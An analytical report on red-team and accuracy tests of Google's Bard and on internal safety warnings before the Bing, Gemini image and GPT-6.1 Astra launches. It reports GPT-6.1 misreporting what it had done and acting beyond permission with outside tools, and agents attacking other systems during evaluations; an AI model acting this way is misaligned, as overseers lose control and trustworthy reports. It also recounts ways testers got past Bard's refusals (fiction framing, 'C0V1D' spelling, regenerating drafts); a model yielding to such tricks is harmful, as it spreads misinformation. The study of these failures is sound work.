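In April 2023 two organisations published tests of how easily Bard would write propaganda. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Misinformation on Bard, Google’s new AI chat* describes tests of 100 false narratives on themes such as climate, vaccines and antisemitism. Researchers spent up to 15 minutes on each, trying different prompts. Bard failed if it produced false text without a disclaimer, and got a "mixed" mark if it added one. It failed on 78 narratives, got a mixed mark on 18, and produced no false text on the other four.

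Bard usually refused or disagreed when the researchers asked simple questions. They got past its guardrails by asking it to play a character, or by spelling Covid as "C0V1D". *With the right prompts Google's Bard can easily jump its guardrails* (Prakash, 2023) describes one case in which they asked for a fantasy book about a government that invents an illness to control people. Bard's filters could therefore stop a journalist who asked directly for vaccine misinformation, but still let through much of the same material as fiction. The filters worked better on vaccines, where Bard failed on five of ten narratives, than on climate, where it failed on all ten.

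The score of 78 shows that a determined person could get clean propaganda out of Bard on most of these subjects within 15 minutes, not that Bard granted 78% of requests. If the researchers tried ten prompts per narrative and Bard had a 14% chance of complying with each, it would fail on about 78 of 100 narratives while refusing six out of seven requests.

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, ran a similar test in which Bard wrote misleading essays on about 76 of 100 known falsehoods, according to a Bloomberg story carried by BusinessLIVE (2023). The two tests were probably scored differently, so their similar results may not confirm each other. In a repeat of NewsGuard's test that August, Brewster and Sadeghi (2023), in *Red-Teaming Finds OpenAI’s ChatGPT and Google’s Bard Still Spread Misinformation*, counted an answer as misinformation even if Bard went on to debunk it. The Center's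 figure would be 96 by that rule. It may be higher than NewsGuard's because the Center's researchers could keep trying for 15 minutes, while NewsGuard's analysts never needed more than three tries when they succeeded.

Google told Prakash that it would act against hateful or dangerous content and that its rules forbade using Bard to mislead others. It also said that users who pushed Bard's limits would help improve it. NewsGuard's repeat test in August is a rough check on that last claim. Bard produced 80 of a fresh set of 100 falsehoods, compared with 76 in the earlier test. The difference is small enough to be chance, so Bard had not clearly got worse, but four months of public use had brought no visible improvement on this measure. Google did not answer two emails from NewsGuard about the result.

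Both tests are more relevant to the reviewers' general worry about false information than to what the testers wrote. Someone who asks for a fantasy book about a fake illness knows it is fiction, so the person at risk is whoever reads the text later without knowing where it came from. The employee who complained about scuba advice was instead worried about someone who asks a sincere question and believes the answer.

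### Errors on sincere questions

Within a week of the launch, a reporter for the Associated Press spent several hours asking Bard sincere questions. According to *Google's AI-powered Bard is put to the test* (Liedtke, 2023), Bard got most of his biography right but gave him a degree from the University of California, Berkeley, instead of San Jose State University. It also invented jobs for him at three leading newspapers. He called such mistakes fairly easy to spot. That was true for him, but an employer who asked Bard about a job applicant would have no reason to doubt the degree.

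He also asked for a short story about Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the blood-testing company Theranos. One of Bard's three drafts said the jury had convicted her on every charge. Another correctly said she was convicted on four charges but left out her four acquittals. A reader who compared the drafts would have noticed the contradiction, as Google had hoped, but one who read only the incorrect draft would have been misinformed about the verdict.

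Rahsepar, Tavakoli and Kim tested Bard more systematically. They asked it 40 questions about lung cancer and its screening, three times each, and two radiologists marked the answers. *Radiology* published the results in June 2023, according to AuntMinnie's *ChatGPT bests Google Bard for correct lung cancer question responses*. In 120 attempts, Bard got 62 right, 11 partly right and 24 wrong, and left 23 unanswered, so about a quarter of the answers it gave were wrong. Google's ordinary search engine did about as well on the same questions, with 66 right and 27 wrong, and was far more consistent from one attempt to the next.

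The same month, Morreel, Verhoeven and Mathysen (2024) gave six chatbots a Belgian medical licensing exam in *Microsoft Bing outperforms five other generative artificial intelligence chatbots*. Bard answered 58 of 95 multiple-choice questions correctly, or 61%, which was also the students' average. But 22% of its answers contained a hallucination, which the researchers defined as an untrue statement or an obvious error of reasoning. When asked how likely a 40-year-old woman was to have a child with Down syndrome, Bard gave the correct figure followed by a percentage that contradicted it, "about 1 in 100 (3%)".

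Morreel and colleagues also found by chance that users could sometimes get past Bard's guardrails by asking again. Bard refused to answer 13 of the medical questions, but when the researchers typed "please regenerate draft", sometimes repeatedly, it answered nine of them, two wrongly.

Bard did worst when researchers asked it for sources. Chelli, Descamps and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews*, took 11 published reviews of research on shoulder injuries and asked chatbots to find studies that met the same criteria. They counted a reference as hallucinated if at least two of its title, first author and year were wrong. By that rule, Bard hallucinated 95 of its 104 references, and it found none of the 109 papers the human reviewers had used. References are unusually hard for a language model because a plausible title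 and surname are useless unless the paper exists.

The researchers' method may have made the problem look somewhat worse. They tried each request with and without a minimum number of papers and kept whichever version produced more results, which may have favoured padded lists over more cautious ones. But even if half of Bard's invented references were padding, most of its remaining references would still have been fake.

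These results leave little doubt that Bard was often wrong on specialist questions. They don't give an error rate for ordinary use, because doctors chose the questions, and few people would ask a chatbot to find randomised trials of shoulder surgery. Most of the results also come from a later version of Bard than the one Google launched. Morreel and colleagues list its model in June as PaLM 2, the successor to LaMDA, and Chelli and colleagues used a version from July. The Associated Press trial and the April propaganda tests are closer to what the staff testers saw. None of the tests included questions about landing a plane or scuba diving, so they make those two complaints more believable but don't confirm them.

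### Bard and its rivals

Some employees thought Bard was safer than its competitors. This belief can be checked against ChatGPT, because several researchers gave both chatbots the same questions. Besides the medical tests above, *Embracing Large Language Models for Adult Life Support Learning* compared the two on questions about reviving patients, and *Use of large language model-based chatbots in managing the rehabilitation concerns* compared their advice to stroke survivors and caregivers.

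| Measure | When | Bard | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer questions answered correctly (Rahsepar and colleagues) | Published June 2023 | 62 of 120 | 85 of 120 (GPT-3.5) |
| Medical exam questions answered correctly (Morreel and colleagues) | June 2023 | 58 of 95 | 64 of 95 (GPT-3.5), 72 of 95 (GPT-4) |
| References that were not hallucinated (Chelli and colleagues) | Summer 2023 | 9 of 104 | 84 of 139 (GPT-3.5), 85 of 119 (GPT-4) |
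| Life-support questions answered correctly | October 2023 | 34 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| Stroke advice that graders found accurate | February 2024 | 22 of 30 | 22 of 30 |

In the summer of 2023, Bard was slightly behind on the exam (against GPT-3.5, the free version) and far behind on references. It was level or a little ahead in the two later tests, though its lead on life support could easily be due to chance. Because the tasks changed along with the dates, these results don't show that Google was catching up. *Systematic Review on Large Language Models in Orthopaedic Surgery* found studies with opposite results within one specialty. In one study, Bard beat ChatGPT on standardised questions by 58% to 47%, but in another it lost by about 50% to 69%.

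Bard did better on propaganda than OpenAI's best model. NewsGuard got GPT-3.5 to write false text on 80 of 100 narratives in January 2023, and GPT-4 to do so on all 100 in March. Bard did so on 76 in April, which is clearly better than GPT-4's result but too close to GPT-3.5's to tell the two apart. When Brewster and Sadeghi repeated the test in August, they also found GPT-4 more persuasive than Bard, with fewer disclaimers. Bard refused three times to write a post claiming that the furniture company Wayfair trafficked children, while GPT-4 produced one on the second attempt.

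Bard also gave no "fatal" answers on the medical exam, where 20 questions included an option that would endanger the patient. The other five chatbots gave one each. A difference of one answer may well be luck, but it is consistent with Bard's habit of declining medical questions (23 of 120 in the lung cancer test) and with Liedtke's impression that Bard was tamer than Microsoft's chatbot.

The employees who called Bard unreliable and those who called it safer than its rivals could therefore both have been right. In 2023 it tended to be less accurate than GPT-4 and to refuse more questions. Accuracy scores count refusals as wrong answers, so Bard scored 52% on the lung cancer questions, although it got 64% of those it answered right. For a patient, no answer is usually better than a wrong one, so a chatbot can come last on a test and still be one of the less dangerous ones to ask.

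These results are out of date, since Google has replaced the model behind the chatbot several times. In 2025, a team repeated the lung cancer test with newer systems. Gemini got 74% right, just behind OpenAI's o3-mini at a little over 75%, according to Radiology Business' *Are LLMs ready for radiology?*. That is a large improvement on Bard's 52%, although part of the gain may come from answering more of the questions. If Gemini attempted every question, its accuracy on attempted questions was only about ten percentage points higher than Bard's two years earlier.

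### From dangerous answers to injuries

Accuracy scores count harmless errors and dangerous ones together. In *Accuracy of Prospective Assessments of 4 Large Language Model Chatbot Responses*, Yau, Saadat and colleagues (2024) looked specifically for dangerous advice. In November 2023 they asked the free versions of Bard, ChatGPT, Bing and Anthropic's Claude ten questions that patients might ask in an emergency, and five emergency physicians graded the answers. Across the four chatbots, the share of answers the physicians judged dangerous ranged from 5% for a bad cold to 35% for a sore throat or back pain.

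The physicians' examples included using a defibrillator without starting chest compressions while waiting for it, and moving someone who had fainted into fresh air without checking for injuries. They also counted advice to begin resuscitation before feeling for a pulse. That choice is debatable, because standard first-aid guidance tells untrained bystanders not to spend time looking for one. The graders agreed with one another only moderately. Yau and colleagues found no significant difference in danger between the chatbots, but with ten answers from each, they could have detected only a very large difference.

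The closest outside evidence to the testers' safety complaints comes from eight months after launch, when specialists reading answers from Bard and its rivals still found advice that they thought could hurt people. But the specialists were grading text, and no patient acted on it. Showing that Bard injured someone would require finding a person who asked it a question, followed the answer and was harmed as a result.

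In two documented cases, the harm was legal and reputational. In one, Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, was trying to end his court-ordered supervision early, and his motion cited three cases that did not exist. Axios' *Michael Cohen admits to using fake AI-generated court cases in legal filing* (2023) reports that he admitted in a sworn declaration, unsealed in December 2023, that the cases came from Bard. The judge found no bad faith and imposed no sanctions, according to OECD's *Michael Cohen Submits AI-Generated Fake Legal Citations in Court Filing* (2024). Cohen had used Bard like a search engine to look up cases, a use that Bard's product lead had conceded Google could not prevent.

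The other case harmed people who had not used Bard. James Guthrie, an accounting professor in Australia, used it to research a submission to a Senate inquiry into the big four consulting firms, and it produced false allegations about them. Information Age reports that his group "unreservedly apologised". The AI Incident Database, a public register of harm involving AI, lists the episode and reproduces a Guardian story that describes the allegations as serious wrongdoing claims. The disclaimer on Bard's page did not protect the firms, because they were not the ones reading it.

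Both cases involve the kind of failure that Chelli and colleagues measured, convincing but made-up details. They came to light because the false claims went into official documents that someone had a reason to check, such as a judge looking up citations or a consulting firm reading allegations about itself in a parliamentary submission.

Injuries from bad safety advice are much harder to trace. A doctor who treats a diver for surfacing too fast may never learn where the diver got the idea. Suppose Bard's advice had injured 20 people and each case had a 5% chance of reaching the news with Bard's name attached. There would still be a 36% chance that the public heard of none of them. A lack of reported injuries would therefore be weak evidence that Bard was harmless, and no evidence that it injured anyone.

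The testers predicted that some of Bard's answers would cause injury if people followed them, but did not claim that any already had. Such a prediction can be sound even if nobody ever follows the advice. A company deciding whether to launch a product also has to work with predictions, because any injuries would come afterwards.

### What a delay would have prevented

Any claim about what delaying Bard's launch in the spring of 2023 would have achieved is a guess, partly because outsiders can no longer test the version Google released. The later tests still make some guesses more plausible than others.

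A few weeks would probably have been enough to fix particular dangerous answers that testers had reported, but would not have stopped Bard from inventing things. In July 2023, four months after launch and with a new model, it still made up nine out of ten references, and in August it still wrote false narratives for NewsGuard as readily as it had in April.

A company that insisted on reliable references before launch might still have had no chatbot to sell three years later. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper, tested 300 references on the intensive care of brain injuries and strokes, generated by OpenAI's GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4. Of these, 85, or 28%, cited publications that didn't exist. Gemini was not in the test, and the researchers used stricter rules than Chelli and colleagues, so the figure isn't directly comparable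 with Bard's.

A delay would also have sent some of Bard's users to its rivals. It would have prevented little of the harm from propaganda, because GPT-4 produced it more readily than Bard did. People looking for references would have been better off with ChatGPT, but GPT-3.5 still invented about 40% of its references in the shoulder study. If it invented case law at the same rate, a person who took three citations from it, as Cohen did from Bard, would have had a 78% chance of getting at least one fake.

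## Internal warnings before three other AI launches

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled a model shortly before its planned release because it had done badly in safety tests. Microsoft released its Bing chatbot in February 2023, and Google released Gemini's image generator a year later, even though the products had worried employees at each company. Comparing these cases with Bard helps show what was unusual about Google's decision and what was common in the industry. The relevant details in each case are who gave the warning, what evidence they had, whether they could stop the launch and what happened next.

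### Microsoft's Bing chatbot

The warnings at Microsoft came much earlier than the evaluation of Bard. According to The New York Times, ethicists and other employees warned in several documents around May 2022 that the chatbot Microsoft was planning could fill Facebook groups with false information, make people worse at critical thinking and weaken the facts that society relies on. That was about six months before ChatGPT came out and about nine months before Microsoft launched its chatbot.

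But these were predictions about society, which nobody could check by testing one chatbot, and they gave engineers little to fix. Some employees made a narrower objection: a search engine was a particularly bad place for a chatbot that sometimes got facts wrong. This was easier to test, and Microsoft's own launch demonstration turned out to contain errors. (A Google employee raised much the same objection to Bard at the all-hands meeting in March 2023.)

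Three people involved in the work told The New York Times that the ethicists also got no answers about what data OpenAI had used to develop its systems, although transparency was one of Microsoft's principles. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, replied that experts from across the company had worked on Bing and that key people had access to the training data. Both accounts can be true if the ethicists were not among those key people.

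Crampton also said that Microsoft had made the chatbot more accurate by linking it to Bing's search results. Such a chatbot can base its answers on pages the search engine has just found, instead of relying only on what the model learned in training. This addresses the worry about false statements better than the worry about critical thinking, since people may check a chatbot less if it is usually right.

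The people who gave the warnings seem to have had little power to stop the launch. Crampton's office wrote Microsoft's responsible AI policies, but five current and former employees said the company did not consistently enforce or follow them. A separate group, Ethics and Society, trained and advised product leaders. In the summer of 2022, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, decided the technology was ready and pushed every product team to adopt AI. In October, the company moved most of Ethics and Society's members to other groups. ChatGPT had not yet been released, so the race that followed its release can't explain the reassignments.

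The few who remained joined the Bing team's daily meetings, which probably gave them a closer view of the product than Bard's reviewers had from another division. In December, John Montgomery, an AI executive, emailed them that their work remained vital. After the launch, they recorded further concerns, including that people might mistake a chatbot that used "I" and emojis for a human. Gennai's team had a similar worry about Bard, and Google limited Bard's use of personal pronouns, so Google's reviewers may have had more influence here. Microsoft laid off the rest of Ethics and Society in mid-March 2023. Crampton said hundreds of employees still worked on ethics, but that figure doesn't show whether any of them could delay a product.

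The best-known document from Microsoft is an email that Sam Schillace, a technology executive, sent in March 2023. He called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about "things that can be fixed later". Bing had already launched in February, so the email isn't evidence of why Microsoft released it. It is better evidence of how one executive wanted colleagues to approach the next products.

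He argued that the first company to introduce a new kind of product wins in the long run, sometimes with a lead of only weeks. Bard is a counterexample of sorts, though Google had advantages that most latecomers lack. Bard came out about six weeks after Bing's chatbot, and two years later Android Authority described its successor, Gemini, as one of the most popular chatbots on the market.

Whether a company can leave a fault to fix later depends on the harm the fault could do before then. Microsoft dealt with Bing's bizarre replies by limiting the length of conversations, which fits Schillace's description well. A company can also correct bad diving advice later, but the correction won't help a diver who has already followed the advice.

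### Gemini's image generator

Employees tested an uncensored version of Gemini's image generator. One former employee told WIRED that the prompt "rapist" tended to produce dark-skinned people, according to Android Authority. Employees asked for more time to fix such problems. They also urged the product team to block images of people altogether, because they feared the system would portray some people insensitively.

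Google released the feature in February 2024 without that block, and it failed in the opposite way. Users found that it drew racially diverse Nazis and showed people of colour when asked for a US senator from the 1800s. Two Black senators did serve in the 1870s, so an occasional picture like this would have been accurate. Google then stopped the feature from generating people.

Android Authority suggests that Google overcorrected in response to the testers' feedback. As a hypothetical example, suppose the uncorrected model gave dark skin to 80% of the criminals it drew and 5% of the doctors, and engineers added an instruction that brought the figure to 40% for every request. The pictures of criminals and doctors would become less stereotyped. But 40% of German soldiers from 1943 would also have dark skin, when the right figure is close to zero, because the instruction would apply even where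 the historical setting largely determines people's race.

The testers were therefore right that the model wasn't ready, but it failed publicly in a different way than they had feared. More time might not have prevented that failure, because people looking for racist stereotypes are likely to test prompts about crimes and occupations. If they kept finding problems, engineers might have strengthened the same correction.

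Blocking images of people would have worked because it didn't require Google to predict how the model would go wrong. It would also have removed a feature that many users wanted, but Google imposed the block anyway after the embarrassment. It had once done the same with its earlier image models. An equivalent for Bard would have been to refuse all requests for instructions on landing a plane or scuba diving until an expert had checked the answers.

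It is unclear who could have imposed the block. In Android Authority's summary, the employees "asked" and "urged", which suggests the decision belonged to the product team. Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council was reviewing Gemini models by then, but the summary doesn't mention whether the request reached the council. The account of the request for more time comes from a single former employee, though the pictures that users published are not in dispute.

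### OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. The model was expected to appear in ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The article also cites a Wall Street Journal report that researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

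The evidence came from tests of alignment, meaning how closely a model's behaviour matches what people want from it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) that GPT-6.1 was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was more deceptive, and did not always tell users truthfully what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

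Both faults matter more in a model that works alone for long periods than in a chatbot like Bard. A user who hands over a long task relies on the model's own report of what it did. The second fault, unauthorised behaviour, may also be a side effect of making the model more persistent. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. A model that has learned to work around obstacles may also work around the need for permission.

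Comparing a new model with an old one is a practical way to set a standard, because researchers can give both the same tasks and count the failures without agreeing on how much deception would be acceptable in principle. But the standard depends on the older model, so a new model can pass and still be bad if the older one was bad.

The older model seems to have been a demanding comparison. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its "most aligned model to date" in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026. One of its tests followed an incident in which AI agents compromised another organisation's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. Researchers gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and left tempting targets nearby, to see whether the models would attack those instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to reach the targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. GPT-6.1 could therefore have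 been worse than Astra and still better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol. Jain's "didn't quite" suggests a narrow miss, but it comes without a score or a threshold.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what a model needs before release, the company's leaders can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees their decisions. The published rules therefore make the group advisory, as Gennai's team appears to have been with Bard. The difference is that the framework also bars the leaders from deploying a model whose abilities cross certain danger thresholds until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

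It is unclear whether this rule stopped GPT-6.1. The framework tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It doesn't track deception, but deception matters indirectly because a model with dangerous abilities may need safeguards against its own misbehaviour. In support of such safeguards, the company can argue that the model shows very few signs of deception. OpenAI had already put GPT-6 Astra in its highest category for cybersecurity, so any lapse in the next version's alignment would have been serious.

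But by then OpenAI was already adding to these rules. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it now required "stronger evidence of aligned behavior" throughout training and needed an approach that went beyond the framework. The standard that GPT-6.1 failed to meet may have been part of this newer approach. Outsiders can't tell whether it was a fixed limit that left the leaders no choice or a judgement they made after seeing the results.

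The leaders had also accepted delays, pausing some training for two weeks that summer and keeping their largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Checking models for dangerous behaviour used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. At an all-hands meeting reported in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed coordinating a voluntary safety pause with rival companies, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. GPT-6.1's testers thus reported to leaders who were talking about slowing down, whereas Bard's reviewers worked under an executive who had called releasing AI the company priority.

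Some of the pressure to slow down came from current and former industry employees. Siddiqui links OpenAI's new caution to employee resignations, viral warnings from former researchers and disclosures about AI agents escaping their test environments. The article came out 17 days before the cancellation, so it isn't evidence about GPT-6.1, but it suggests that public criticism may have prompted some of the caution that formal review is supposed to produce. That criticism also makes the cancellation weaker evidence of a healthy safety culture, because a company under attack for recklessness has a reason to be seen being careful. Beaumont notes that OpenAI's announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump.

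Cancelling GPT-6.1 probably hurt OpenAI less than cancelling Bard would have hurt Google. OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on the market, and demand for it was so high that OpenAI had paused new subscriptions to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. In March 2023 Google had no public chatbot to compete with ChatGPT.

The gap was also short. On 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation, OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), its safety report on the next version, which has a section headed "Blocker Deception". GPT-6.1 never came out, but customers waited only a few weeks longer for a new model. This may be why Beaumont described a delay, while Zeff wrote that OpenAI was scrapping the release.

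### Release standards and advisory reviews

| Launch | Who warned | Evidence | Power to stop it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing chatbot, February 2023 | Ethicists and other employees | Written predictions, with little information about training data | None reported | Microsoft launched it, then limited conversations |
| Bard, March 2023 | Two reviewers | An unpublished risk evaluation | Apparently advisory | Their director changed the evaluation, and senior leaders approved a limited launch |
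| Gemini image generator, February 2024 | Employees testing the model | Examples of racist pictures | None reported | Google launched it, then removed images of people |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI's researchers | Alignment tests against the previous model | Advisory under the 2025 framework | OpenAI cancelled the release |

Google and Microsoft both had reviewers with little power and managers in a hurry. In Bard's case, though, someone reportedly removed a recommendation against the launch before the decision-makers saw the document. Nothing similar appears in the accounts of the other three cases. Bard's reviewers also had unusually little time. Gennai's team typically took months to test an AI system, but Google pushed to shorten the process, and the reviewers could not keep up with Bard's new models and features even by working evenings and weekends, according to Android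 Authority's summary of the WIRED history.

The one cancelled launch is the only one in which the company is known to have measured the product against a release standard. There are good reasons to think this helps. A manager who disagrees with a reviewer's "high" risk rating can change it to "medium", since both ratings are opinions. But if a test shows that a model deceives users more often than the last one did, the manager has to find a fault in the test or release the model despite the result.

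Written rules can make that second choice harder to hide. In its framework, OpenAI promises to document the advisory group's decisions and reasoning, and lets employees request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation. Under a similar rule at Google, the two reviewers could have learned what the leaders were told about Bard.

Even OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its own requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, then announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. After ChatGPT appeared, Google also planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept, but the public learned of that from a leaked presentation.

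A standard also covers only the harms its writers thought to include. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so it would not cover bad diving advice. Google's thresholds for Gemini 3 would not cover it either. A poorly chosen standard might have made Gemini's failure more likely. If Google had required the image generator to avoid racial stereotypes and tested only for those, the version that drew racially diverse Nazis could have passed easily.

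Four cases are far too few to show that a release standard caused OpenAI to stop. If one of the four launches was going to be cancelled for an unrelated reason, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the one with the standard. OpenAI also differed from the others in its leaders' attitude, how little it stood to lose by waiting, and the political pressure it faced, and any of these could explain the result. The cases are also not independent, because Google was responsible for two of them and much of what is known about Bing and Bard comes from the same newspaper article.

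In 2020, Google decided that its chatbot Meena was too risky to release, though nobody has reported that Meena failed a measured standard. ChatGPT did not exist yet, so Google had much less to lose by waiting than it did with Bard. The strength of the competition may therefore affect launch decisions as much as the reviewers' powers do.

All four cases are also known because they made news. Employees have little reason to tell a reporter about a warning that proved wrong, and companies rarely announce that they have dropped a product. Zeff calls OpenAI's decision "a rare case", but only publicly known cases can be counted.

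This kind of selection can make reviewers look much more accurate than they were. Suppose reviewers objected to 100 products, all of which went on sale, and 20 of them failed in public. If reporters learned of half the objections to the failures but only one in 40 of the others, they would write about 12 objections, 10 of which had proved right. Readers would conclude that reviewers were right 83% of the time, when the true figure was 20%.
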